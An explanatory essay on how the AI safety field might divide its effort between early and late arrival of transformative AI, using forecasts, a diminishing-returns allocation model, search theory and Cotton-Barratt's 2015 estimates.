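# Diminishing returns and the division of AI safety effort between early and late AI arrival

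## What it means to divide effort between arrival dates

AI safety is the field that tries to prevent advanced AI from causing a catastrophe. It includes research on how AI systems behave and how people can keep control of them, as well as work on law, policy and institutions. Much of this work is preparation for the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change civilisation, or to take over from humanity if it is misaligned (pursues aims its makers did not intend). Nobody knows when it will arrive. Forecasters disagree, and many who give a range instead of a single year give one that covers decades.

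Preparing for an early AI arrival takes different work from preparing for a late one, so a field with limited people and money has to decide how much effort to give each. Effort usually brings diminishing returns, with the hundredth researcher on a problem adding less than the tenth. If that holds here, the date for which extra work does the most good at first may stop being the best once enough people have moved to it, and a field that divides its effort may do better than one that puts everything into a single date.

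### How the date changes the work

An arrival-date world is a scenario defined by when transformative AI arrives, such as "by 2028" or "after 2036". People commonly sort these worlds into early, middle and late. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to advanced AI, uses three such worlds in its research note *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They are defined by a somewhat narrower event, the full automation of AI research and development, which happens by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

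If transformative AI arrives in 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably develop it first, and progress afterwards will be very fast. As now, there will be no binding international agreements on transformative AI and no major US government spending on safety research. By 2035, China may be in front, newcomers may have overtaken today's leading companies, and governments will have had years to get used to AI roughly like today's. Forethought considers China and the United States about equally likely to lead by 2045. The AI safety community will by then have had two more decades to learn and save money, though it may struggle to find good uses for the money.

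A detailed plan for reducing risk with existing techniques might specify which checks a company should run before it lets AI systems do its research, and who has the authority to halt the work. Such a plan is very useful if AI arrives in 2027, because nobody will have time to invent much else. If AI arrives in 2045, the plan will probably be obsolete by then. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, only in 2017, and 2045 is about twice as far from now as 2017 is.

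Outreach to students has the opposite profile. A seventeen-year-old who becomes interested in AI safety at the end of 2026 is eighteen at the end of 2027 and has had no chance to act on it. By 2035 the same person is 26 and may have worked for a few years in a laboratory or a ministry. By 2045 they are 36 and old enough to run one.

Founding a research field can take longer still. The philosopher Toby Ord recalls meeting Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, when Dafoe was trying to start a field called AI governance and Ord did not know what the phrase meant. Hundreds of people now work in the field, and governments compete for their time. Someone who was sure in 2016 that transformative AI would arrive by 2019 would have thought the project pointless.

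Other kinds of work can also be sorted by arrival date. Forethought classes supporting candidates for state or junior national offices as work that suits later arrival, since those offices can lead to higher ones. It says the same of building an AI safety community in China, which takes years and matters more if China ends up leading. Shares in today's leading AI companies suit early arrival, because the chance of a crash or a new rival grows with time. Work on an AI company's internal rules can matter within months. Advising the US government is useful for nearly any arrival date, and a researcher who trains on problems specific to early arrival can turn to others if AI comes later. But the overlap is only partial, because some work, such as founding a field, can't be done in the last six months before it is needed.

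### How wide the forecasts are

Ord argued in 2026 that forecasters cannot name the year AI will arrive. If they could, the field would simply prepare for that year. Ord's main example was Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who is well known for expecting AI early and who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo publishes a full probability distribution for when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project, the small research nonprofit Kokotajlo leads, calls this milestone Top-Expert-Dominating AI. In the version Ord examined, the most likely year was 2028, the median (the date by which arrival is as likely as not) was 2030, and the 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050.

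Ord sorted that distribution by US presidential term. It gave a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later. By Kokotajlo's estimate, anyone who planned only for the most likely term would probably have planned for the wrong one.

Ord's own forecast is later and wider. It is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. The median is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away and about a one in five chance of arrival within five years.

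Forecasts like these go out of date quickly. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI coding had improved faster than the forecasters expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave dates for a lesser milestone, the Automated Coder, which is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The table compares these August figures with the two distributions above. Its rows cover three different events, so differences between them partly reflect different definitions.

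| Forecaster | Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | AI that could take over if misaligned and doubles the rate of progress | about 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |
| Kokotajlo, as Ord read it | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | Automated Coder | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |
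| Halstead, August 2026 | Automated Coder | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |

Kokotajlo's 80% range for the Automated Coder is narrow, at little more than three years. Lifland's extends past 2070, although both start from the same model and differ only in their inputs and how much they trust it. For Top-Expert-Dominating AI, readers commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update quote a Kokotajlo median of November 2028. If that is correct, slightly more than half of Kokotajlo's probability now falls within the current presidential term, compared with the 28% Ord counted.

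Forecasts moved earlier again in the autumn. On 30 September Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, gave a US Senate subcommittee a personal guess of about 50% that AI companies will have automated the whole research process by the end of 2028. Six weeks later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) reported in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They changed their forecasts because METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and that AI itself caused most of the speed-up.

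Recent forecasting results give some reason to take the earlier dates seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions and concluded that nearly everybody had expected slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, while the heads of AI companies were only a little too optimistic. Someone who predicts the next year's capabilities well may not be as good at predicting an event that has never happened, but these results do count against relying on older forecasts of slower progress.

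Later arrival remains plausible for two reasons. First, other forecasters expect later dates. A reader of the August update reported that Metaculus, a site that pools many people's predictions, had a median of February 2033 for artificial general intelligence on 4 September. Second, the AI Futures Project's forecasts since August have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, and its November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A planner also has to account for the chance that governments or companies slow AI down on purpose, which adds probability to later dates.

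Dividing effort makes sense as long as more than one arrival date is likely enough to plan for. Ord's figures easily meet that condition, as do Lifland's from August. Someone who is nearly certain that AI will arrive in 2027 or 2028 has much less reason to divide their effort.

### Probability, tractability and leverage

A planner needs to know how much work has already been done for each possibility, as well as how probable each one is. Suppose a student has an exam on Friday with one question, on either genetics or ecology. The teacher's hints make genetics more likely, at 60%, but the student has already revised genetics for twenty hours and has not started on ecology.

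The two possible questions are the student's two worlds, with *probabilities* of 60% and 40%. The *effort already present* is twenty hours in one and none in the other. *Tractability* is how much progress a given amount of effort makes on a problem. Suppose ten hours of study, starting from nothing, would raise the chance of passing by 30 percentage points if the question is on ecology, but only 20 if it is on genetics. Ecology is then the more tractable subject.

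The *marginal return* is what the next hour adds, given the hours already spent. Suppose one more hour of genetics adds 1 point and the first hour of ecology adds 4. Ecology has the higher marginal return partly because it is easier and partly because the student has neglected it. A subject's *returns curve* plots the chance of passing against the total hours spent on that subject, and the marginal return is the curve's slope. Returns are diminishing where the curve flattens as hours increase.

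Each of these gains is real only if the right question comes up. An hour of ecology adds its 4 points if the question is on ecology and nothing if it is on genetics. *Leverage* is the marginal return of effort in a world, supposing that this world is the real one. To compare the two subjects, the student multiplies leverage by probability:

- genetics: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 points expected from the next hour
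- ecology: 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points expected from the next hour

So the next hour should go to ecology, although the question will probably be on genetics.

In AI safety, the worlds are possible arrival dates for transformative AI, the hours are years of work and sums of money, and passing is a good outcome from that arrival. Forethought separates the same two quantities, the probability of a scenario and the leverage of work within it. It defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if the scenario holds, which is equivalent when the strategy is one more unit of work.

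Distinguishing the probability of an arrival date from that probability multiplied by leverage clears up many disagreements about dates. One person says that transformative AI could be here in three years and that the field must prepare for that now. Another answers that ten or twenty years is more likely. They may hold identical forecasts, because the first is talking about leverage multiplied by probability and the second about probability alone. Similarly, the student can expect a genetics question and still be right to study ecology.

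### The question

The student's calculation shows how to spend one hour, but not the next ten. The first hour of ecology adds 4 points, but the fifth may add 3 and the fifteenth only 1, while genetics is still worth 1 point an hour and is still the more likely subject. If ecology kept adding 4 points an hour, the student should spend every hour until Friday on it. If the gain shrinks, the student may eventually do better by going back to genetics. Whether that happens before Friday depends on how fast the gain shrinks and how many hours are left.

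The AI safety field could put all its effort into the arrival-date world where a unit of work now does the most, or choose a mixed allocation, which divides effort between two or more worlds. The choice depends on how likely each world is, how tractable its problems are and how much effort it already has.

How to divide effort between arrival dates is a question about a field's total effort, and what one person should do is a separate question. Suppose fifty students pool their notes and will pass or fail together. One student with a free hour can treat the marginal returns as fixed, since a single hour hardly changes them, and study whichever subject benefits most from an extra hour. If all fifty reason this way without talking to each other, they will all study the same subject, such as ecology.

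People also differ in what they can do. An engineer at a leading AI company is well placed to prepare for AI arriving in 2027, while a school pupil is not, even if they agree on the probability of every date. A field can therefore divide its effort between arrival dates when each person in it prepares for only one.

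## The case for a mixed allocation

If a planner can estimate how likely each AI arrival scenario is and how tractable safety work would be in it, and can guess the shape of the returns curve, they can calculate the best way to divide the field's effort. Unless returns barely diminish, the best division puts some effort into more than one scenario.

### The model

In a simple model, a field has 100 person-years of work to divide among three possible worlds, in which transformative AI arrives early, in the middle or late. If the field aims *x* person-years at one world, the chance of a good outcome there rises by *t* × *f*(*x*), where *f* is the returns curve and *t* is the world's tractability. The curve has the same shape in all three worlds, and *t* scales its height.

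As with the two exam subjects, the planner multiplies this improvement by the world's probability, *p*. The product *p* × *t* is the world's weight, *w*. The field then chooses its three efforts to make

*w*₁*f*(*x*₁) + *w*₂*f*(*x*₂) + *w*₃*f*(*x*₃)

as large as possible, while the efforts add up to 100.

The model simplifies the real decision. In the model, work aimed at one world does nothing in the others, and a good outcome is worth the same in all of them. A planner who values the outcomes differently can multiply each world's weight by the value of a good outcome there. The model also counts everyone's work together, as if the field were a single actor.

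Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, applied a model of this kind to AI, comparing AI that arrives within two decades with AI that arrives in the five decades after that. The value of an extra unit of work on either problem was the probability of having to face that problem times the chance that the extra unit solves it. Cotton-Barratt concluded that the field might want "a portfolio of separate efforts" for the two scenarios, and warned against forgetting one of them or looking for a single strategy that handles both.

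In the invented numbers below, the middle world is the most probable. A given amount of work achieves the most in the early world, perhaps because people already know which companies and techniques they are dealing with, and the least in the late world.

| World | Probability | Tractability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Middle | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 |
| Late | 0.30 | ½ | 0.15 |

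The early world is the least likely of the three but has the largest weight. The weights add up to 1.10, which is not a problem.

### Equal marginal returns

Suppose the field has divided its 100 person-years so that one more would add 0.010 to the total in the early world and 0.006 in the middle one, after weighting by each world's probability. Moving a person-year from middle to early then gains about 0.004. Moving another gains slightly less, because the early world's marginal return falls as it gains effort and the middle world's rises as it loses effort. Further moves stop increasing the total when the two returns are equal.

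So in the best allocation, the last person-year adds the same amount in every world that gets any effort:

*w* × *f*′(*x*) = λ, for every world with *x* above zero.

Here *f*′(*x*) is the slope of the returns curve at *x*, and λ, which is the same for all these worlds, is roughly what the field would gain from one extra person-year in any of them. A world should get no effort only if its first person-year would add λ or less, since otherwise moving some effort there would increase the total gain.

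If returns diminish everywhere, any allocation that meets these conditions is the best one. A curve that flattens never rises above its tangent at any point. So when the field shifts effort between worlds, the total return changes by at most the sum of each world's change in effort times its marginal return at the starting allocation. That marginal return is λ in every world that had effort. In a world that had none, it is λ or less, and effort there can only increase. Since the budget is fixed, the changes in effort sum to zero, so the total return can't rise. If returns increase anywhere, this proof fails, and an allocation with equal marginal returns may even be a bad one.

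A planner can also reach the best allocation one step at a time. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on how returns to charity change with spending, recommends funding the option with the best marginal return until another option has a better one, then switching. By induction, the best way to spend *N* dollars is to spend *N* − 1 dollars in the best way and put the last one wherever it then does the most good. With diminishing returns, an earlier dollar to a cause does at least as much good as a later one, so the planner never has to undo a choice.

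### Solving for the shares

How much effort each world gets depends on how quickly the curve flattens. With logarithmic returns, *f*(*x*) = ln *x*, every doubling of effort adds the same amount, so going from 10 person-years to 20 helps as much as going from 50 to 100. Cotton-Barratt used this curve, arguing that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten, but warned that the results depended heavily on this assumption. The slope of ln *x* is 1/*x*, so the equal-returns condition becomes *w*/*x* = λ, and each world's effort is proportional to its weight. The early world gets 0.50 out of 1.10, or 45%, the middle world gets 41%, and the late world gets 14%.

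With a second family of curves, *f*(*x*) = *x*^α, the planner can set how fast returns fall by choosing the curvature exponent α, which lies between 0 and 1. Doubling the effort multiplies the result by 2^α, an increase of 23% at α = 0.3, 41% at 0.5 and 87% at 0.9. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, modelled the returns to giving through the charity evaluator GiveWell with a curve equivalent to α = 0.625, according to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*.

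The slope of *x*^α is α*x*^(α−1). Setting *w* × α*x*^(α−1) equal to λ and solving for *x* shows that effort is proportional to *w*^(1/(1−α)). At α = 0.5, the exponent 1/(1−α) is 2, so effort is proportional to the square of the weight. Squaring the weights gives 0.25, 0.2025 and 0.0225, so the shares are 53%, 43% and 5% (101% in total because of rounding). At α = 0.9, the exponent is 10, and a world with twice the weight of another gets 1,024 times the effort. As α approaches 0, the exponent approaches 1 and the shares approach those for logarithmic returns.

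With linear returns, *f*(*x*) = *x*, an extra person-year is worth 0.50 in the early world, 0.45 in the middle one and 0.15 in the late one, however many people are already there. Moving people between worlds can't make these values equal, so the best allocation puts everyone in the early world, even though an extra person-year there is worth only about a tenth more than in the middle one.

| Returns | Exponent on weight | Early | Middle | Late | Best mix against all effort in the early world | Equal three-way split against the best mix |
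|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 | 45% | 41% | 14% | n/a | n/a |
| α = 0.3 | 1.43 | 49% | 42% | 9% | 65% more | 4% less |
| α = 0.5 | 2 | 53% | 43% | 5% | 38% more | 8% less |
| α = 0.9 | 10 | 74% | 26% | 0% | 3% more | 21% less |
| Linear | none | 100% | 0% | 0% | the same | 27% less |

The logarithmic row has no values in the last two columns because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. As a quirk of the formula, any plan that gave a world no effort would count as infinitely bad. The 0% at α = 0.9 is rounded down from a tiny positive share, which would give the late world about one working day a year from a field of a thousand people.

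### What the best mix is worth

At α = 0.3, putting all 100 person-years into the early world yields 0.50 × 100^0.3, or 1.99 in the model's arbitrary units. The best mix yields 3.28. It puts 49 person-years into the early world, which lowers the early contribution only from 1.99 to 1.61. The other 51 add 1.67 in worlds that would otherwise get no work. The field would need more than five times as many person-years to match the best mix by working on early arrival alone.

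The equal split does only 4% worse than the best mix here. For a planner who believes returns fall this fast, it therefore matters little whether the early world gets 45% or 50% of the effort. Leaving out a world that has a large weight loses much more.

At α = 0.9, by contrast, the best mix beats full concentration by only 3%, which is less than the likely error in any of the inputs, while an equal split loses a fifth of the value. Planners with identical forecasts can disagree about whether to spread effort at all if one assumes α = 0.3 and the other α = 0.9, so it matters a good deal which value fits AI safety.

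How much a plan should change with the forecast also depends on the returns curve. Suppose new evidence moves three percentage points of probability from the early world to the middle one, so their probabilities become 0.22 and 0.48. The weights for the early, middle and late worlds become 0.44, 0.48 and 0.15. With logarithmic returns, the shares go from 45/41/14 to 41/45/14, so about four people in a hundred should move from the early world to the middle one. With linear returns, the whole field should move from the early world to the middle one.

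When returns diminish only slightly, a small revision to an estimate can still move the best allocation by a large amount, although *Concave and convex altruism* treats stability under small revisions as a general benefit of diminishing returns. At α = 0.9, the same three-point revision cuts the early share from 74% to 30%. The claim holds up better at α = 0.5, where the early share drops from 53% to 43% and a field that kept its old shares would lose less than half of one per cent of the achievable value.

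### Leverage and weight

Work on early arrival may well have several times the leverage of work on late arrival, and arguments for concentrating on one date often start from this claim. But the difference in leverage doesn't settle how many people should work on early arrival.

A world's weight is *p* × *t*, regardless of how many people work on it. Its leverage is *t* × *f*′(*x*), which doesn't depend on *p* and falls as more people work on it. The table shows both for a field with logarithmic returns that currently has 20 person-years on early arrival, 60 on the middle and 20 on late.

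| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person-years now | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Leverage now | 0.100 | 0.017 | 0.025 |
| Probability × leverage now | 0.025 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 |
| Person-years in the best mix | 45 | 41 | 14 |
| Leverage in the best mix | 0.044 | 0.024 | 0.037 |
| Probability × leverage in the best mix | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.011 |

Work on the early world now has six times the leverage of work on the middle world. After allowing for the probability of each world, the next person-year does more than three times as much good in the early world as anywhere else, so it should go there. But only about 25 of the 80 person-years now spent elsewhere should move, because by then the advantage is gone. If all 80 moved, the last would add 0.005 in the early world, less than the 0.0075 it added before moving.

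In the best allocation, leverage is still 1.8 times as high in the early world as in the middle one. Moving people to early-world work would not help, because the middle world is 1.8 times as probable. Leverage in the best allocation is always inversely proportional to probability, regardless of tractability. So a field neglects early arrival only if the ratio of early to later leverage is larger than the ratio of the later world's probability to the early world's.

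*Concave and convex altruism* suggests that nobody needs to organise these moves. Donors who each look for the best remaining opportunity should use up the good ones and then go elsewhere, much as competing firms use up opportunities for profit. This works if people move one after another and can see where others have gone. The process fails if eighty people read the same article in the same week, each conclude that early work is three times as valuable, and all change jobs, because they overcrowd early work and neglect the alternatives.

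### When a world should get nothing

Logarithmic and power curves give every world a share of the effort because their slope is infinite at zero, which implies that the first hour of work on a neglected world is worth more than an hour spent anywhere else. It is more plausible that the first person-year adds a limited amount, in which case the best allocation can give a world no effort even though returns diminish everywhere.

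If *f*(*x*) = ln(1 + *x*/10), the marginal return falls to half its starting value after ten person-years. Effort should go first to the early world, where the first person-year is worth most. After only 1.1 person-years, the early world's marginal return has fallen to the middle world's, and further effort should be divided between the two. The late world's first person-year is worth less than a third of the early world's, so it becomes worth doing only when the early world has 23 person-years and the middle world has 20. A field with 40 person-years should therefore put none into the late world. A field with 100 should put 49 into the early world, 43 into the middle and 8 into the late.

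The US Navy faced this problem during the Second World War. Its Antisubmarine Warfare Operations Research Group had to advise on where ships and aircraft should look for submarines when they could never search the whole sea. Bernard Koopman, a mathematician in the group, wrote up a solution in a confidential report in 1946 and published an open version in *The Theory of Search* (Koopman, 1957). *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953) had already addressed the general question of how to divide limited effort between two related tasks for the best overall result.

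Engler (1970), in *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory*, sets out the derivation. An object lies in one of several regions, each with a known probability, and the searcher has a fixed length of track to sail or fly. Koopman assumed that the searcher wanders at random inside a region, so some of the track crosses water already covered. If the object is there, the chance of finding it is then 1 − *e*^(−*z*), where *z* is the area swept divided by the area of the region. The curve has diminishing returns, and the value of the first mile is finite. A world with a given AI arrival date corresponds to a region, and a good outcome corresponds to finding the object. A larger region is like a less tractable world, because the same track covers it more thinly.

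Suppose there are two regions of equal size and the object is in the first with probability 0.7. Under Koopman's formula, the searcher puts all the track in the first region until *z* reaches about 0.85. By then the search would have had a 57% chance of finding the object if it was there. If the searcher has found nothing, the two regions are now equally likely to hold the object, so the searcher should divide any further track evenly between them. If the budget runs out before *z* reaches 0.85, the second region gets no track, even though the object had a 30% chance of being there at the start.

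Richardson (1986), in *Search Theory*, considers an object that could be anywhere on a plane, with a bell-shaped probability centred on one point. The best plan is to search a disk around that point and, as more search time becomes available, widen the disk while also searching the middle again. Doubling the disk's radius takes sixteen times as much searching. Searchers have used the theory to look for a hydrogen bomb lost off Spain in 1966 and the submarine *Scorpion* in 1968. de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, extended the theory to other returns curves, since the exponential curve suits military searches better than work such as prospecting for oil.

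A search party learns something when it fails to find the object, but the AI safety field won't learn whether its work on late arrival was any good until AI arrives. This difference doesn't change the best plan. Engler reports that Koopman studied what happens when more effort becomes available after a search has failed. If the searcher distributes the extra effort as well as possible, each region ends up with the total it would have had if the searcher had known the whole budget from the start. Richardson states more generally that when the object stays put and returns diminish, a plan that is best at each step is also best overall.

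### Spreading without risk aversion

Investors also spread their money, but they do it to get steadier results, and will usually give up some expected gain for them. The grant-maker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, tries instead to be risk neutral. Its essay *Worldview diversification* explains that an investor who loses everything goes bankrupt, while a philanthropist whose grants achieve nothing suffers no comparable penalty. The organisation still divides its money between quite different ideas of how to do good. It argues that this can maximise expected value when several of the ideas are plausible and putting everything into one would bring strongly diminishing returns.

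The allocation model's total is also an expected value with no deduction for variability, and the results of its best mix vary a lot. At α = 0.5, that mix gains 14.5 units if AI arrives early, 6.5 in the middle and 1.1 if AI arrives late. An extremely cautious planner who wanted the same gain whenever AI arrives would need a very different division, with 76% of the effort in the late world, where work achieves least, and only 5% in the early one. The gain would then be 4.4 units in every world, against an average of 6.9 for the best mix.

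The two motives are easiest to tell apart when returns are linear. A risk-neutral planner should then put everything into the option with the highest expected value, as *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* shows for a funder choosing between causes. A risk-averse planner might still split resources. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving*, a philosophical article, argues that aversion to either risk or unknown odds can be a good reason to give to several organisations instead of only the most promising one.

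Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, takes the opposite view of risk. Snowden argues that people may be cautious with their own welfare, but should maximise expected welfare when they choose between gambles with other people's. Snowden still finds reasons to support several charities, and thinks the most persuasive ones apply more to large grant-making institutions than to ordinary donors. This fits the model, because one person's gift hardly moves a charity along its returns curve, so the best choice for the first dollar is normally still the best for the last. A large institution's budget can move a charity far enough along the curve to change which choice is best.

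Diminishing returns make a planner cautious about resources. If a field with 100 person-years accepts an even chance of having 300 or none, its expected effort rises by half. But at α = 0.5, its expected impact falls by 13%, assuming it divides whatever it has in the best proportions, so even a planner who is risk neutral about impact should refuse. *Concave and convex altruism* describes such a planner as risk averse about money.

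Regret can also distort the choice. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, reports that Ord considers it an error to choose the plan that minimises regret over the one that maximises impact. People dread spending years on a project that AI's arrival makes obsolete, but a decision can be right in expectation even if it leaves them feeling like a "chump", in Ord's word. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt noted a similar difficulty with early-arrival work, since it is hard to ask someone to spend twenty years preparing for something that probably won't happen.

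A mixed allocation guarantees that much of the field's work will be aimed at the wrong date. In the three-world example at α = 0.3, the average share is about two thirds. Putting all the work into the middle world, which is the most probable, would cut that share to 55%, but the expected result would be 45% lower than with the mixed allocation.

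## The case for giving early arrival more than its probability

If transformative AI arrives in three years rather than twenty, the field will have had much less time to prepare and probably far fewer people. An extra unit of work adds more when the total is small, so diminishing returns are a reason both to spread effort across arrival dates and to give early arrival a larger share than its probability.

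Suppose fifty people are preparing for arrival in three years and another fifty for arrival in twenty. By the time each group's work is needed, the first will have done 150 person-years and the second 1,000. If returns are logarithmic and the two problems are equally tractable, one more person-year adds almost seven times as much to the early problem. The extra person-year should therefore go to the early problem unless late arrival is nearly seven times as likely as early arrival.

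### A calculation from 2015

In 2015, Cotton-Barratt quantified this argument by comparing two periods in which roughly human-level AI might arrive, the two decades to 2035 and the five decades from 2035 to 2085. The comparison leaves out arrival after 2085 because present work would probably matter less by then.

In 2015 almost everyone thought late arrival much more likely than early arrival. Cotton-Barratt saw two considerations that might outweigh this difference. First, people have a better idea of what will be useful in the near future than of what will be useful later. Second, late arrival may eventually receive many times as much work, from a richer world, while only people working now can prepare for early arrival.

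The first of two models compares what one extra unit of present work adds to each problem. The answer is a product of three ratios:

value of early work ÷ value of later work = (*p*ₑ ÷ *p*ₗ) × (*n*ₑ ÷ *n*ₗ) × (*r*ₗ ÷ *r*ₑ)

Here *p* is the probability that the field will face the problem, and *n* is the relevance of present work, which is lower the less people today can foresee about the AI they are preparing for. The total work the problem will have received by the time it needs a solution, including future work, is *r*. The third ratio is inverted because, with logarithmic returns, an extra unit of work is worth less when the total is larger.

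The estimates came from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Cotton-Barratt worked. They discussed the probabilities before estimating them, but did not discuss the other quantities beforehand.

| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability, early to later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7 | 0.22 |
| Relevance of present work, early to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
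| Total work by the time AI arrives, later to early | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |
| Work done up to 2015, later to early | 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5, 10 | 3 |

With the medians, the first model gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so an extra unit of work on early arrival was worth about three times as much as one on later arrival, even though later arrival was four to five times as likely.

This model treats everyone else's future work as fixed, an assumption Cotton-Barratt doubted. Work today often attracts more work, as when a paper interests students who then write their own. The second model takes this to an extreme by assuming that the work on each problem grows exponentially until AI arrives, so raising the total by 1% today keeps it 1% higher from then on.

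Suppose the field has done 100 person-years of work on early arrival and 300 on later arrival. One more person-year raises the first total by 1% and the second by a third of 1%. With logarithmic returns, a 1% larger total adds the same chance of success whether the total is 300 or 30,000, so the amount of future work no longer matters. The value of work on early arrival relative to later arrival then depends only on the probabilities and the work already done, and it equals 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on later arrival is therefore about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival.

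Cotton-Barratt designed the models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them. Preparing for one of early or late arrival is not several orders of magnitude more valuable than preparing for the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than a typical opportunity in the other. Cotton-Barratt concluded that people who prepare for later arrival should aim above all to attract others to the work and, more tentatively, that the field should do more about early arrival.

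### How far to trust the factor of three

The first model's result is sensitive to the estimates used. Keeping the median probability but using the next-lower estimates for relevance and total work gives 0.22 × 1 × 5 = 1.1, while using the next-higher estimates gives 8.8. Using the lowest estimate for every ratio gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion, and thought better estimates would be worth some effort because few people had studied these quantities.

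When total work *r* is uncertain, the comparison depends on the expected value of 1/*r*, which can be much larger than 1 divided by the expected total. If a problem is equally likely to receive 50 or 500 person-years, the average is 275, and 1/275 is about 0.004. But the average of 1/50 and 1/500 is 0.011, three times as much. Using the expected value of 1/*r* favors whichever problem has the less predictable total. That may well be later arrival, because interest in AI safety could grow enormously or collapse over half a century.

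The shape of the returns curve matters even more. Cotton-Barratt noted in an appendix that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the conclusions. With a curvature exponent of 0.5, ten times the total work lowers the marginal return by a factor of only 3.16, the square root of ten. The first model then gives a ratio of early to later value of 0.22 × 1.5 × 3.16, or about 1.04, and the advantage of early work nearly disappears. With linear returns, the ratio is 0.33, so later work is three times as valuable. The argument from neglect therefore works only if returns fall quickly. Planners who doubt that they do would have to base the case for early work on the probability of early arrival or the tractability of the work.

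The full models include two more ratios, which Cotton-Barratt left out of the main calculation because they were probably close to 1. One allows for different growth rates in the second model, and the other allows for different uncertainty about how hard each problem is. Even if the plausible range of difficulty covered six orders of magnitude for one problem and three for the other, the answer would change by only a factor of two.

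Cotton-Barratt also thought that, without doing the calculation, people would tend to neglect early arrival, because their attraction to close, concrete problems is weaker than their reluctance to spend years on something that probably won't happen. But if early-arrival work becomes so prominent that the public takes it as a prediction, and AI doesn't arrive early, the field may look silly and people may pay less attention to the risk from later arrival.

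### What share early arrival should get

The factor of 3.3 applies only to the next unit of work, so it is no reason for the whole field to prepare for early arrival.

If later arrival will receive ten times as much work, early arrival gets one eleventh of the total, or 9%. With logarithmic returns, the best total for each is proportional to its probability times its relevance. This product is 0.22 × 1.5 = 0.33 for early arrival and 1 for later arrival, so early arrival should get about 25% of all work, measured by its relevance. That is a large increase, but later arrival would still get three quarters of the work.

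The factor of ten does not affect the 25%, which depends only on the weights. If only the probabilities counted, early arrival's share would be 0.22 out of 1.22, or 18%. The estimate that present work is 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival raises this to 25%. One of the five estimators put that ratio at 0.5, which would cut the share to 10%, and the highest estimate, 3, would raise it to 40%.

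The two models also differ less on the best division of work than on where the next unit should go. In the second model, early arrival has received a quarter of the work so far, and its best share is 18%. The first model implies more work on early arrival and the second implies less, but the best shares are only seven percentage points apart.

Estimates have shifted toward early arrival since 2015. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts now fall well before 2035, in the period that most of the Oxford estimators considered less likely. Someone who now considers the two periods equally likely, and still thinks present work is 1.5 times as relevant to the earlier one, should aim to give early arrival 60% of the total effort.

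These are shares of all the work anyone will do on either problem, including work after 2035 if AI has not arrived by then. Under the 2015 medians, raising early arrival's share from 9% to 25% takes about an eighth of the work that would otherwise go to later arrival, because each unit of work becomes 1.5 times as relevant when it moves. If people working before 2035 were going to do less than an eighth of the later-arrival work, the first model implies that all of them should prepare for early arrival and leave the rest to their successors. A modest share of the work over seventy years can therefore be nearly all the work done in the first twenty. The second model gives a reason not to go that far, because it assumes there will be few successors unless somebody starts the work and attracts them.

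### Easier targets and higher risk

In 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Ord that most people in the field should focus on early arrival. He accepts much of Ord's argument for taking a wide range of dates seriously, but thinks work on the early ones has more leverage. One reason is that early arrival is more neglected. If AI takes longer, world leaders and many others will probably start to work on AI safety, and existing projects will have time to produce results.

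Greenblatt's other reasons would hold even if every date had received the same amount of work. Early arrival is easier to prepare for because less will have changed, including the leading companies, their techniques and the politicians in charge. Greenblatt also expects people to reason better about a concrete, nearby situation than about a distant one. These are claims about tractability, and in the allocation model, higher tractability raises the early world's weight and its best share of effort.

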